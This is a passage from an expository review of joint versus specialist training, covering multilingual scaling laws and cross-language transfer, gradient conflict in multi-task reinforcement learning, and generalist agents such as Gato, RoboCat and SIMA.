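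The joint model has a clearer advantage in how much text it needs, which is only 28% as much per language as a single-language model. This matters little for English but a great deal for languages where no more text exists. A joint model can also translate, which a set of single-language models cannot do.

A small error in the exponent would change the comparison. If it were 1.02 instead of 0.97, the joint model would need 10% more training computation than the separate ones. Scaling laws also become less accurate beyond the range of the experiments they were fitted to. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fitted several laws to small models, then tried to predict the losses of a larger one trained for longer on 200 languages. Every law was less accurate than it had been on small models held back for testing, and the typical error of the best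 one rose fivefold. The extrapolation suggests that one broad model and many narrow ones need similar amounts of training computation, but it does not settle which needs less.

### Which languages help each other?

The scaling law treats all languages alike, but some pairs get along much better than others. Longpre and colleagues measured this with models of 2 billion parameters. They first trained a model on 42 billion tokens of one language and noted its loss. They then trained a bilingual model on equal amounts of that language and another, and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

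score = (2 × 42 billion − tokens the bilingual model needed) / 42 billion.

A bilingual model that needs exactly 84 billion tokens scores 0. Half of those tokens are in the target language, so the other language has neither helped nor hurt. A positive score means the other language replaced some of the target text, and a negative score means the model needed extra target text to make up for the other language. The researchers measured all pairs of ten languages this way and estimated the scores for other pairs from fine-tuning experiments, producing a matrix that covers 38 languages.

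Most scores were negative. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, which means the model needs, by the score's definition, about 12% and 20% more text in the target language than a single-language model does. Sharing a language family also helped, but less than sharing a script. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, while Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language considered.

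Help was often one-sided. Across all pairs, the correlation between the scores in the two directions was −0.11, so whether language A helps language B is almost no guide to whether B helps A. Pairs with the same script and language family helped each other more evenly. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, ahead of French (16) and Spanish (13), but it lost the most efficiency when it shared a model with other languages.

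The scores can be mostly negative even though the negative ψ indicates that languages help each other. A score measures the net effect in a network of fixed size, where two languages have to fit into the same 2 billion parameters. The scaling law counts that crowding as loss from limited size, so ψ reflects only the benefit of the extra text. If this explanation is right, scores should rise as networks grow and fall as training continues, when limited size accounts for more of the remaining loss. Longpre and colleagues found both trends. Pairs that interfered in small models had scores closer to zero in large ones.

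### Is the number of languages to blame?

Several recent papers argue that researchers have blamed the number of languages for harm caused by problems in the training data. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. English always made up 40 billion of these, and between 25 and 400 other languages shared the rest. In one series of runs, each of these languages got a share proportional to how much text it has. The other series used temperature sampling, a common adjustment that gives languages with little text more than their proportional share.

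| Other languages in training | English loss, natural shares | English loss, larger shares for small languages |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

When each language kept its natural share of the training text, adding languages did not make the model worse at English. When temperature sampling gave small languages larger shares, English loss rose by about 1%. The other large languages followed the same pattern, but their loss rose by up to 0.1 under temperature sampling, partly because the added languages replaced some of their text. Their loss rose less when the amount of text in the earlier languages was left unchanged. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the curse of multilinguality comes from limited capacity and from oversampling low-quality text, not from the number of languages as such.

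That conclusion is reasonable for English, but the test with natural shares was easy because most of the added languages have so little text that they took up hardly any of the training. By the utility ranking from the previous section, a network may fail to learn tasks that rare, in which case performance would suffer in the added languages rather than in English. A stable English loss therefore cannot show whether the model learned its 400th language. The smallest mixture also already had 25 other languages, so the experiment did not test how adding the first 25 affects English.

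Data quality also matters. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, trained bilingual models with 3 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and one of 13 other languages for *ÜberWeb* (DatologyAI, 2026). Replacing the English half with better English text improved results in 12 of the 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average. The company infers that many reported losses come from poor data rather than limited capacity. But each model had only two languages, so the experiment doesn't show how adding a third or a thirtieth would affect performance. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) offers some support for looking beyond the number of languages. It predicts each language's loss from the combined transfer within the mixture, and its fits held for models with 50 million to 1.46 billion parameters.

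A mathematical argument also suggests that languages need not take up much room. A network represents meanings as lists of numbers called embeddings. One block of these numbers can represent a concept, such as "dog", in every language, and a second block can mark the language. The second block can be short, because the number of clearly distinct markers grows exponentially with its length. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proves that 30 extra numbers would be enough for 7,000 languages.

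This removes one possible reason for the curse, but the proof assumes that all languages express the same concepts, and it covers only how meanings are arranged. A model also has to learn each language's words and grammar, and the proof does not show that training would find such an efficient arrangement. In small experiments with up to 100 languages, Bafna and colleagues found the curse in four of eight set-ups. It was generally absent when the tested languages kept a large amount of text. They point out that earlier studies used the same name for their findings but differed in how much text the tested languages kept and in which languages they tested.

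But adding languages can still hurt a model when the amount of text per language stays the same. Dag and colleagues compared models trained on 12 and on 200 languages with the same number of tokens per language, and the ordinary models trained on 200 did worse on the original 12. Mixtures of 32 experts cut that penalty by 83%, which suggests that limited capacity is the main cause. The average loss can hide remaining harm to individual languages. In one representative case, the researchers restored the average loss after adding languages, but many of the original languages were still worse off. Their main models used at most 590 million parameters per token, so the penalty may be smaller in larger models.

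The curse can be much stronger in a narrow task. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested models that rewrite informal spellings in standard form. Performance peaked at two or three languages on average and had dropped by about 40% at 12 languages, even though the total amount of training data grew with each language. When the total was held fixed, performance dropped by about 52%.

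Training on a task in several languages after pretraining seems less likely to harm a larger model's performance. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) trained models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families on mathematics and on calling software tools. Adding languages generally helped or made no difference, and languages with little text gained the most. The only clear decline was in the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, when it was trained to call tools in more than four or five languages. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights did not show this decline.

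These results suggest that adding languages can make a model worse at each one, depending on the model's capacity and how much text each language keeps. Poor data can increase the loss, but cannot explain why it persists when each language keeps the same amount of text, or why extra capacity reduces it. In models with a few billion weights, the loss can be too small to notice. The controlled experiments stop at 8 billion weights, far below the size of the leading systems, so no public research has measured how much those systems lose by covering many languages.

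### When does a single-language model win?

A third option for a developer who wants a model for one language is to continue training an existing multilingual model on that language alone. Longpre and colleagues compared this fine-tuning with training from scratch, using models of 2 billion parameters. The multilingual model had already trained on 420 languages, with 5% of its text in English and at most 1.4% in any other language.

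The fine-tuned model was ahead at first because it had already been trained on some text in the language. But the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Starting from a multilingual model therefore helped early in training but eventually became a handicap. Longpre and colleagues do not explain the reversal. They also tested only one multilingual mixture, and a different mixture or longer multilingual training could move the crossover. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the multilingual model. That is fair if someone else has already released the model, but it makes fine-tuning look more efficient than it is if the developer has to build it.

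Few languages have enough text to reach the crossover. In the collection that Longpre and colleagues used, French has 363 billion tokens and Russian 705 billion, but Hindi has 7.9 billion and Swahili 0.77 billion. A Swahili model would have to read all its text almost 190 times to reach even 144 billion tokens, and it would learn less from each repetition. Newer collections are larger, but the shortage largely remains. The one behind *ÜberWeb* has 743 billion tokens of Chinese but only 25 billion of Hindi.

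With enough text, training a single-language model from scratch works better than drawing on other languages, but larger models need more text to reach that crossover. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach it grows as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters. Since computation is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, the number of tokens grows as N^0.65. By that estimate, a model ten times larger would need about 4.5 times as much text, or roughly 640 billion to 1.3 trillion tokens for 20 billion parameters.

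## Why is it hard to train one agent on many reinforcement-learning tasks?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts the agent's network so that its policy, the way it chooses actions, collects as much reward as possible over time.

Joint training can hurt performance far more in reinforcement learning than in multilingual models. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (Hassanpour, Janjua and colleagues, 2025) collects results on a standard set of ten robot tasks, where a plain joint agent had a 49% success rate and ten separate agents had 90%. Newer methods have nearly closed the gap on those ten tasks. On larger and more varied sets, the evidence is mixed, and joint agents that do well often need much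 larger networks or help from specialist agents.

### What makes interference worse

Tasks can have very different reward scales. Many agents have a critic, which estimates how much total reward will follow from the agent's actions. Suppose the critic's estimates are 10% too high in two games, one with typical scores of 10 and the other with typical scores of 10,000. The errors are 1 and 1,000. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so the second game's gradient is about 1,000 times as large and dominates the joint update. Scales also change during training. An agent collects more reward as it improves, so a task can begin to dominate the updates as the agent gets good at it.

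The critic's training targets also depend on its own estimates. A common target is

target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next situation),

where γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and training on another task raises all the estimates for this one by 1. In a task with no end, the targets then rise by 0.99. Even if the critic fits the new targets perfectly, its error shrinks only from 1 to 0.99, and it needs 69 such rounds to halve the error. In supervised learning, the correct answers stay fixed, so the network can recover faster.

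An agent's behavior also determines its training data. An agent that gets worse at a maze may stop reaching the exit and then have few new successes to learn from, whereas a language model that gets worse at German still trains on good German text.

Tasks also differ in how long they take to master. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) trained one agent on 200 tasks and found that learning speeds differed substantially. If a developer gives every task equal practice, the agent spends much of its time on tasks it has already mastered, but it may forget those tasks if the developer cuts back on them.

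Finally, a network can gradually lose its ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. One sign is a growing share of dormant units, which output almost nothing whatever the input. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu et al., 2026) found that loss of plasticity and gradient conflict often slowed learning when one agent handled a broad set of tasks.

These problems are worst for agents that start with little or no training. Zhu and colleagues' language model avoided the damage, but it could already do each of its tasks to some extent.

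### Early remedies

One early approach was to distill several specialists into a single network. *Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) trained a separate expert on each of eight Atari video games, then trained one student network to reproduce the experts' choices of action. The student came close to the experts on seven of the eight games, so one network had enough capacity for most of what the experts could do. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in learning by trial and error. Imitation avoids several of the problems above because the experts provide stable targets and their action probabilities have the same scale in every game, but the developer has to train all the specialists first. Gato, a later generalist agent, also learned by imitation.

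*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) trained the specialists and the shared policy at the same time. Each task had its own policy, which was penalized for departing from the shared one, while the shared policy learned to imitate all the task policies. Useful habits, such as how to move down a corridor, could spread between tasks without making the task policies identical. On three sets of 3D tasks (eight mazes, four navigation tasks and eight laser-tag levels), Distral learned faster and more stably than several alternatives, including ordinary joint training.

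PopArt addressed reward scales. Earlier agents often clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which made the scales similar but changed the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost became worth no more than eating a pellet. PopArt instead keeps a running average and spread of the total rewards in each game, and trains the critic on rescaled values. In the earlier example, dividing by each game's scale would turn the errors of 1 and 1,000 into 0.1 each. Whenever the averages change, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer to keep its predictions the same in the original units.

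Two papers from 2018 show how much rescaling rewards helped on 57 Atari games. Both used a score on which random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues reported a median of about 192% for 57 separate agents and 60% for one joint agent, with the same amount of play per game. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues raised the joint agent's median to about 111%. Differences in reward scale accounted for a large part of the loss, but not all of it. Rescaling does not stop competing rewards from interfering with each other, as Munn, Tidd and colleagues point out in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025).

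*Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) prevented damage to earlier tasks by freezing what the network had learned and adding a new column of layers for each new task. Each new column could use the features of the frozen columns. The researchers trained columns on up to three Atari games and then added one for a new game. Earlier training helped on 8 of 12 new games and hurt on 2, while ordinary fine-tuning of a single network helped on only 5. The two games where it hurt show that protecting old skills does not guarantee that they will help with new tasks. The network also grows with every task, so this method avoids interference partly by giving up a fixed size.

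### Removing conflict from the gradients

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, changed the training step itself. Their algorithm, PCGrad, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each task's loss separately.
2. For each task i, go through the other tasks in random order. If g_i has a negative dot product with another task's original gradient g_j, replace g_i with g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) g_j. This removes the part of g_i that points against g_j.
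3. Add up the altered gradients and take a step in the opposite direction, as in ordinary training.

Suppose two tasks have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. The squared length of the second gradient is 2, so the first becomes (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). The squared length of the first is 1, so the second becomes (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1).

| | Ordinary joint training | PCGrad |
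|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradients | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Dot product with task 1's gradient | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dot product with task 2's gradient | 1 | 1 |

A small ordinary step improves only task 2. A PCGrad step improves task 2 just as much and task 1 as well.

With two tasks, a small enough PCGrad step never raises either loss, but PCGrad can also stop training while the total loss could still fall. In the one-weight network from the first section, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions whenever the weight is between −1 and 1, so PCGrad reduces both to zero. Starting from −2 and taking small steps, ordinary joint training moves the weight to 0, where the total loss is 2, while PCGrad stops just past −1, where it is almost 4. Gradients in large networks are very rarely exactly opposed, but the example shows that avoiding harm to every task can conflict with reaching the lowest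 total loss.

Researchers usually test these methods on Meta-World, a simulation in which a one-armed robot does 50 tabletop tasks such as pushing a block, opening a door and pressing a button. The tasks share an input format, but *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) notes that some of the input numbers mean different things in different tasks. The full set is called MT50, and the standard ten-task version is called MT10. In Hassanpour and colleagues' comparison, PCGrad succeeded in 72% of attempts on MT10, and plain joint training succeeded in 49%.

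*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) questions whether removing conflict was the reason for such gains. Kurin and colleagues added up the task losses and used regularization and stabilization techniques common in single-task training. Regularization discourages a network from relying on extreme weights or fitting its data too closely. The plain sum did as well as the specialized methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues suggest that methods like PCGrad may help partly because they act as regularization. These methods also require more computation, since they need a separate gradient for each task.

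Conflict may still be harmful despite this criticism. Munn and colleagues applied a version of PCGrad to robots that learn a single task with several kinds of reward, such as rewards for running fast and penalties for using energy. When rewards conflicted, the method protected those for the main task and altered the others. Across 13 tasks, performance improved by 4.6% on average, with larger gains where there was more conflict (rank correlation 0.74). The method also gave the critic a separate output for each kind of reward, so PCGrad may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the experiment shows that specialists can also suffer interference, because even one task can involve competing goals.

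### One joint agent against ten separate ones

Hassanpour and colleagues compare several later methods on MT10, including their own, ConicGrad. CAGrad looks for an update that helps the worst-off task while staying close to the average gradient. NashMTL chooses the update by solving a bargaining problem between the tasks. ConicGrad keeps the update within a chosen angle of the average gradient.

| Agent | Success rate on MT10 |
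|---|---|
| Ten separate agents | 90% |
| Joint, plain sum of losses | 49% |
| Joint, with a separate output layer for each task | 61% |
| Joint, PCGrad | 72% |
| Joint, CAGrad | 83% |
| Joint, NashMTL | 91% originally, 80% when other researchers repeated it |
| Joint, ConicGrad | 89% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 3 percentage points for ConicGrad and the separate agents, so their results are indistinguishable. NashMTL's score fell from 91% to 80% when the test was repeated, which is a reason for caution about every figure in the table, although the repeated result was uncertain by about 13 points.

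The best joint agents have therefore roughly caught up with the separate ones on these ten tasks, but show little sign of having overtaken them. Hassanpour and colleagues treat the separate agents as an approximate upper limit, meaning they expect joint training to avoid negative transfer at best, even though all ten tasks involve the same robot arm. The separate agents also have an advantage in this comparison because they have ten networks between them.

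### Larger networks and more tasks

The low score for plain joint training may be largely due to the network's small size. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple network with three designs built to reduce interference. The best of these, a mixture of experts called MOORE, succeeded in 83% of attempts on MT10 and 72% on MT50 when they reproduced it. But the three designs had more parameters than the usual simple network. When McLean and colleagues widened the simple network to the same number of parameters, it matched or beat all three. Enlarging it beyond that brought further but diminishing gains.

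The simple network weighted every task equally in the loss, had a separate output layer for each task, and did not alter the gradients. Its results therefore support Kurin and colleagues' view that simply summing the task losses can work well. They also fit the capacity account of interference, particularly because shrinking the critic's layers reduced performance substantially, while shrinking the actor's from 1,024 units to 200 made little difference. The critic has to estimate the value of many actions in every task, which probably requires more capacity than choosing one good action.

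The number of tasks also affected how many of the networks' units were dormant. On MT10, larger networks had a greater share of dormant units, but on MT50 even the largest had almost none. McLean and colleagues conclude that training on more tasks protects plasticity. But they relied on dormant units and other indirect signs, and didn't test whether the networks could still learn something new. Another explanation is that a very wide network has more units than it needs for ten tasks. Success on MT10 kept improving with size even as more units became dormant, which supports this explanation.

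Meta-World is a fairly easy test for joint training because its tasks are short and similar and give frequent rewards. Hansen and colleagues' 200 tasks are much more varied and include walking robots, robot arms, mazes and Atari games. Their agent, Newt, has 20 million parameters. It learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. It predicts values on a compressed logarithmic scale, so games with large scores dominate less. It also reads a written instruction for each task, and its average score fell from 0.438 to 0.371 when the instructions were removed. Scores run from 0 to 1, but a perfect score may be impossible on some tasks, so 0.438 doesn't mean Newt performs 44% as well as a specialist.

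Newt beat two other jointly trained agents overall but did poorly on Atari and two other groups of tasks, where it was often no better than an agent that only imitated demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suggest that tasks in these groups have too little in common. Many Atari games share only their controls, so learning one may use network capacity needed for the others without helping the agent much on them. Larger networks and larger batches of data helped up to a point. The researchers expect adding tasks to require proportionally larger networks and batches but have not tested this.

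Making the network larger is not enough if the training signal is poor. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a standard agent separately on two tasks, each of which was to make a different simulated body run. When the agent learned only from rewards, larger networks helped little or not at all. Agents that also learned to predict what would happen next did better at every network size.

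The researchers then trained an agent called MR.Q on the same 200 tasks as Newt. MR.Q makes similar predictions during training but does not plan with them. It learned faster, scoring 0.11 to Newt's 0.08 after 2 million steps, and the two ended at about the same level. On two smaller groups of tasks, removing the part of MR.Q that learned from predictions made its features less varied. The number of directions needed to describe most of their variation fell from 89 to 21 on one group and from 66 to 15 on the other. Effective rank, a similar measure, predicted performance well in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. However, MR.Q without this part still matched or beat Newt on all four groups of tasks where Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared them, so an agent with less varied features does not necessarily perform poorly.

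### Has the gap to separate agents closed?

Recent results on Atari also nearly close the gap. *Mixture-of-World Models*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, trained one agent on 26 games and reached an average of 110.4% of human performance, compared with 114.2% for 26 separate models. The joint agent had half as many parameters as the separate models combined, so it was about 13 times as large as any one of them. A user who wanted to play only one game would have been better served by the specialist.

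The joint agent in *One Model for All Tasks* had a higher mean score across 26 Atari games than 26 separate agents, but a lower median. Very large gains on a few games can raise the mean even if the agent does worse on many others.

The 200-task benchmark does not give an equally clear answer. Newt trained for 100 million steps in total, an average of 500,000 per task, while Hansen and colleagues trained 200 separate agents for 5 million steps each. If Newt scores lower than those agents on a task, the cause could be interference or just a tenth as much training. McLean and colleagues and Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared joint agents only with one another, so their results show which methods reduce interference but not how much remains.

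Training Newt took only 4.6 days on two consumer graphics cards. But Newt learned partly from 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task, which the 200 separate agents produced. Training those agents took a billion steps, ten times as many as training Newt. Like Actor-Mimic a decade earlier, Newt relied on specialist agents to learn many tasks at once. A developer with demonstrations from people or existing software could skip training the separate agents.

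Broad training was most clearly useful on new tasks. Hansen and colleagues took 20 tasks that Newt had never seen and fine-tuned it on each separately, without demonstrations. After 100,000 steps, the average score was 0.87, compared with 0.48 for agents that started from scratch. The pooling example would lead us to expect this advantage on tasks with little data. But the experiment produced 20 specialists with a broad starting point, so it does not show that a single agent could have learned all 20 new tasks while keeping the original 200.

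## What did Gato and later generalist agents gain from their other tasks?

Gato is a single neural network that DeepMind trained in 2022 to play video games, control robots, describe images and chat. This broad training helped it learn some new tasks but made it worse at learning at least one other. A specialist of the same size and design was much better at Atari games. Later generalist agents have gained more from breadth, mostly from closely related tasks or from pretraining on internet text and images.

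### How Gato works

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, built Gato as a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 1.18 billion parameters. Gato could learn 604 tasks by predicting the next token, as a language model does, because the researchers turned all its data into tokens:

- Text becomes word pieces from a list of 32,000.
- An image becomes a sequence of patches, each 16 pixels square.
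- A button press becomes a whole number.
- A continuous quantity, such as the force at a robot's joint, becomes one of 1,024 levels.

A game is then a long sequence of alternating observations and actions, and Gato plays by predicting the next action. Tasks in the same domain can have identical inputs and controls, so each test begins with part of a successful demonstration that shows which task to perform.

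Gato learned only by imitation. Most of the demonstrations for its simulated tasks came from specialist agents trained with reinforcement learning, so Gato depended on specialists, as Actor-Mimic and Newt did. Control tasks made up 85% of the training mixture, and the rest was text and images.

Gato scored over 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random actions score 0% and the specialist that supplied the demonstrations scores 100%. It averaged 93% on BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with written instructions, but only 31% on 51 standard Atari games.

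These scores don't show whether breadth helped or hurt, because a network trained to imitate only one specialist may also score below that specialist. The hardest BabyAI level allows a better comparison, because two earlier agents were trained on that level alone. They succeeded 77% and 90% of the time, and Gato succeeded 75% of the time. But those agents learned from a million demonstrations, while Gato had about 100,000 for each level.

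### Did its training help with new tasks?

To measure transfer, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data. They pretrained copies of a smaller Gato, with 364 million parameters, on all the remaining data, on only other tasks from the same domain, or on only text and images. They then fine-tuned each copy on up to 1,000 demonstrations of the new task and compared it with a network that had no pretraining.

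| New task | Best starting point | Effect of text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart) | All data, followed by the same domain | None |
| Assembly (a Meta-World task for a robot arm) | All data, followed more closely by the same domain | Harmful |
| Apple foraging (collecting apples in the right order in DM Lab, a 3D world) | Same domain was enough to approach the maximum score | Helpful |
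| Atari boxing | No pretraining | Harmful |

Comparing a copy trained on everything with one trained only on the task's own domain shows what the other domains contributed. The other domains helped with cartpole and assembly. Neither task requires the network to process images, and text and images alone gave no benefit on either, so the help probably came from other control tasks. In apple foraging, the other domains added little beyond what the task's own domain provided. Text and images helped there when they were the only pretraining data, possibly because the task's DM Lab scenes look fairly natural.

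Reed and colleagues suggest that the Atari game Boxing gained nothing because its screen looks so different from the other data. But pretraining on other Atari games didn't help either, which fits the weak transfer between Atari games that *Progressive Neural Networks* had found with ordinary fine-tuning.

In a similar test, a simulated robot arm had to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes. The copy pretrained only on stacking did best overall, ahead of the one pretrained on everything. Data from other domains therefore gave a clear advantage in only two of the five tests.

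Gato's most striking result came from a real robot arm. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned the full-size Gato on them. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task.

That is a large benefit from pretraining, but Gato had already trained on about 16,000 real and 387,000 simulated episodes of stacking a red block on a blue one. The experiment did not include a network pretrained on stacking alone, so it cannot show whether the games, captions and conversations contributed anything, though the simulated stacking test suggests they did not.

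### The Atari specialist

Reed and colleagues also trained a network of Gato's size and design on the 51 Atari games alone. This specialist outscored the average human on 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato. On the other seven, the agents that supplied the demonstrations also scored below the human average.

A second specialist, with only 79 million parameters, learned all 50 Meta-World tasks by imitating 50 separately trained experts, and it succeeded in 96.6% of attempts. The previous section reported 72% for MOORE, but MOORE learned by trial and error. Both this specialist and the first one cover dozens of tasks, so they are narrow only compared with Gato.

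Several design choices held Gato back:

- **Size.** The researchers limited its size so that it could control a real robot 20 times a second.
- **Memory.** Its input held only 1,024 tokens, and a single image can take up more than 100, so it often covered only a few moments of play. In early tests, showing Gato a demonstration of a new task without fine-tuning it made little difference.
- **Imitation.** It had no chance to improve by trial and error.

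These limits may explain why Gato fell short of its teachers. But they also applied to the Atari specialist, so they cannot by themselves explain why the specialist did so much better than Gato. The main remaining difference is the training mixture, since the 51 Atari games made up only 9.5% of Gato's.

Even so, Gato had plenty of exposure to Atari. Atari's 9.5% share of the roughly 524 billion training tokens is about 50 billion, and the Atari dataset contains only 1.26 billion, so Gato went through it about 40 times. A shortage of capacity is a more likely explanation, and by Huang and colleagues' utility ranking, the small share would have made that shortage worse. If this is right, a larger Gato would have closed much of the gap. Performance did rise with size across the three versions the researchers trained, but the largest had 1.18 billion parameters.

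### Two readings of Gato

In 2022, people disagreed about what Gato had shown. Some saw it as a bundle of separate skills that happened to share a network, a view the Atari and boxing results support. Others saw it as an early version of a general agent and expected transfer between its skills to come with scale. Reed and colleagues favored this second view and argued that scaling up the same approach could produce a useful general-purpose agent.

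Gato's internal features could reflect either separate or shared skills. When the researchers mapped these features for 11 tasks, each task formed its own cluster, as one would expect of separate skills. But tasks from the same domain lay close together, and cartpole, which the network had never trained on, appeared next to a related task.

The two readings imply different results for larger agents. If the skills are merely stored side by side, extra capacity can remove interference but the generalist should at best match the specialists, whereas it should overtake them if the skills support one another. None of the successors discussed below tests this with a larger network trained on Gato's mixture. They use more closely related tasks, start from models pretrained on internet data, or do both, so their results are better evidence about which data help than about the effect of scale alone.

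### Gains from related tasks

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) kept Gato's basic design and size, 1.18 billion parameters, but trained the model only on robot arms. The 240 training tasks included stacking blocks, fitting gears onto pegs and lifting fruit.

RoboCat also did better on a subset of the building tasks than a network of the same size trained only on that subset. This is the reverse of Gato's Atari result, and network size cannot explain it. However, RoboCat's additional tasks were closely related to that subset, and some were the same tasks with different blocks or a different stacking order. Part of the gain may therefore be what any specialist would get from more data.

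The second baseline was a set of single-task agents built on vision models pretrained on internet images. Bousmalis and colleagues tried 59 such models and used the best two. RoboCat beat these agents on most tasks, especially on real robots, where demonstrations were scarce. When both learned new tasks, RoboCat did far better with 500 demonstrations than the single-task agents did with 1,000, so pretraining on internet images did not make up for the lack of experience with other robot tasks.

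Capacity still mattered. RoboCat had about three to six times as many parameters as each single-task agent. A smaller version with 364 million parameters did about as well as the full model at stacking in simulation but did worse than the single-task agents at building towers.

RoboCat had almost no advantage on the real-robot stacking benchmark also used to test Gato. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 78% for Gato and 79% for specialists. RoboCat and Gato differed much more on some individual sets of blocks. On one set, RoboCat reached 87% and Gato 58%, while on another RoboCat reached 68% and Gato 96%.

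Broad training followed by specialization worked better on the blue-on-green task. The network trained on the subset of building tasks succeeded in 88% of attempts after fine-tuning on the 500 demonstrations, compared with Gato's 60%. The comparison is inexact because Gato had extra simulated demonstrations of the task but had not previously trained on those blocks. The full RoboCat, which performed this kind of stacking without separate fine-tuning, succeeded in 45% of attempts.

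Video games can also be closely related if they share controls and a point of view. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA, an agent trained to follow short instructions, such as "go to your ship", in 3D games and research environments. SIMA takes the screen image as input, uses a keyboard and mouse, and learned by imitating human players.

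Across seven environments, SIMA did 67% better on average than separate agents each trained on one environment. This improvement is relative, so if a specialist succeeded in 30% of attempts, an agent that did 67% better would succeed in about 50%. SIMA's advantage was statistically significant in every environment.

The specialists used the same pretrained image and video models as SIMA, so the gain came from learning to act in the other environments. Internet pretraining also helped. SIMA did worse overall with a vision network trained from scratch in place of the pretrained models, and the loss was statistically significant in four of the seven environments.

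In another experiment, the researchers trained agents on all the environments but one, then tested them on the one left out. In Goat Simulator 3, the agent that hadn't trained on the game did about as well as the specialist. It was better at skills that many games share, such as navigating or using the left mouse button to pick something up, but worse at actions peculiar to the game.

The 67% warrants some caution because the researchers trained each specialist only once, and nearly all of them for 1.2 million steps, however little data a game had. For Goat Simulator 3, they used the specialist's best result during training to avoid overfitting, but other specialists may have trained for too long. Some of SIMA's advantage may therefore reflect scarce data for each game, as in the pooling example, and could shrink if the specialists had more. Although SIMA beat the specialists, it was still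 much worse than experienced human players on a set of tasks in the game No Man's Sky, succeeding in 34% of attempts compared with their 60%.

### Gains from internet pretraining

Many newer agents start from a large model already trained on text and images, which makes it harder to tell what the other control tasks contribute. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025), for example, builds its agent on Google's Gemini model, so a comparison with the original SIMA cannot separate the benefit of playing many games from the benefit of a better starting model.

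*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) measured the two effects separately. Its Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) starts from a model pretrained on images and text, then learns from 2.2 million demonstrations of robot control, navigation, video games and phone apps. The comparison used a version with about 500 million parameters and less training data. The table shows success rates in percent, except for Procgen, where the figures are percentages of an expert's score. The second row comes from an additional test of how much results vary between training runs.

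| Training | Picking up objects (Habitat) | Tabletop robot arm (CALVIN) | Procgen games | Phone apps | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains, pretrained | 57.0 | 48.0 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 84.7 |
| All domains, pretrained, average of three further runs | 49.5 | 43.8 | 27.2 | 49.2 | 81.7 |
| One domain, pretrained | 54.5 | 35.5 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 82.1 |
| All domains, not pretrained | 9.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 44.4 |

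Szot and colleagues compare the first and third rows and conclude that training on all domains helps everywhere. The further runs weaken that conclusion because their average is below the single-domain result for picking up objects and for BabyAI, and almost the same for phone apps. Only the tabletop arm and perhaps the Procgen games show a gain clearly larger than the variation between runs.

Training on pairs of domains gave a similar pattern. The tabletop arm and Procgen gained a great deal from other domains, while BabyAI and object picking suffered negative transfer from several.

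The effect of pretraining is much larger and appears in every column. Pretraining the part of the model that processes images contributed more than pretraining the language part. The agent scored 24.5% on Procgen with only the image part pretrained, the same as with both, and 7.6% with only the language part pretrained.

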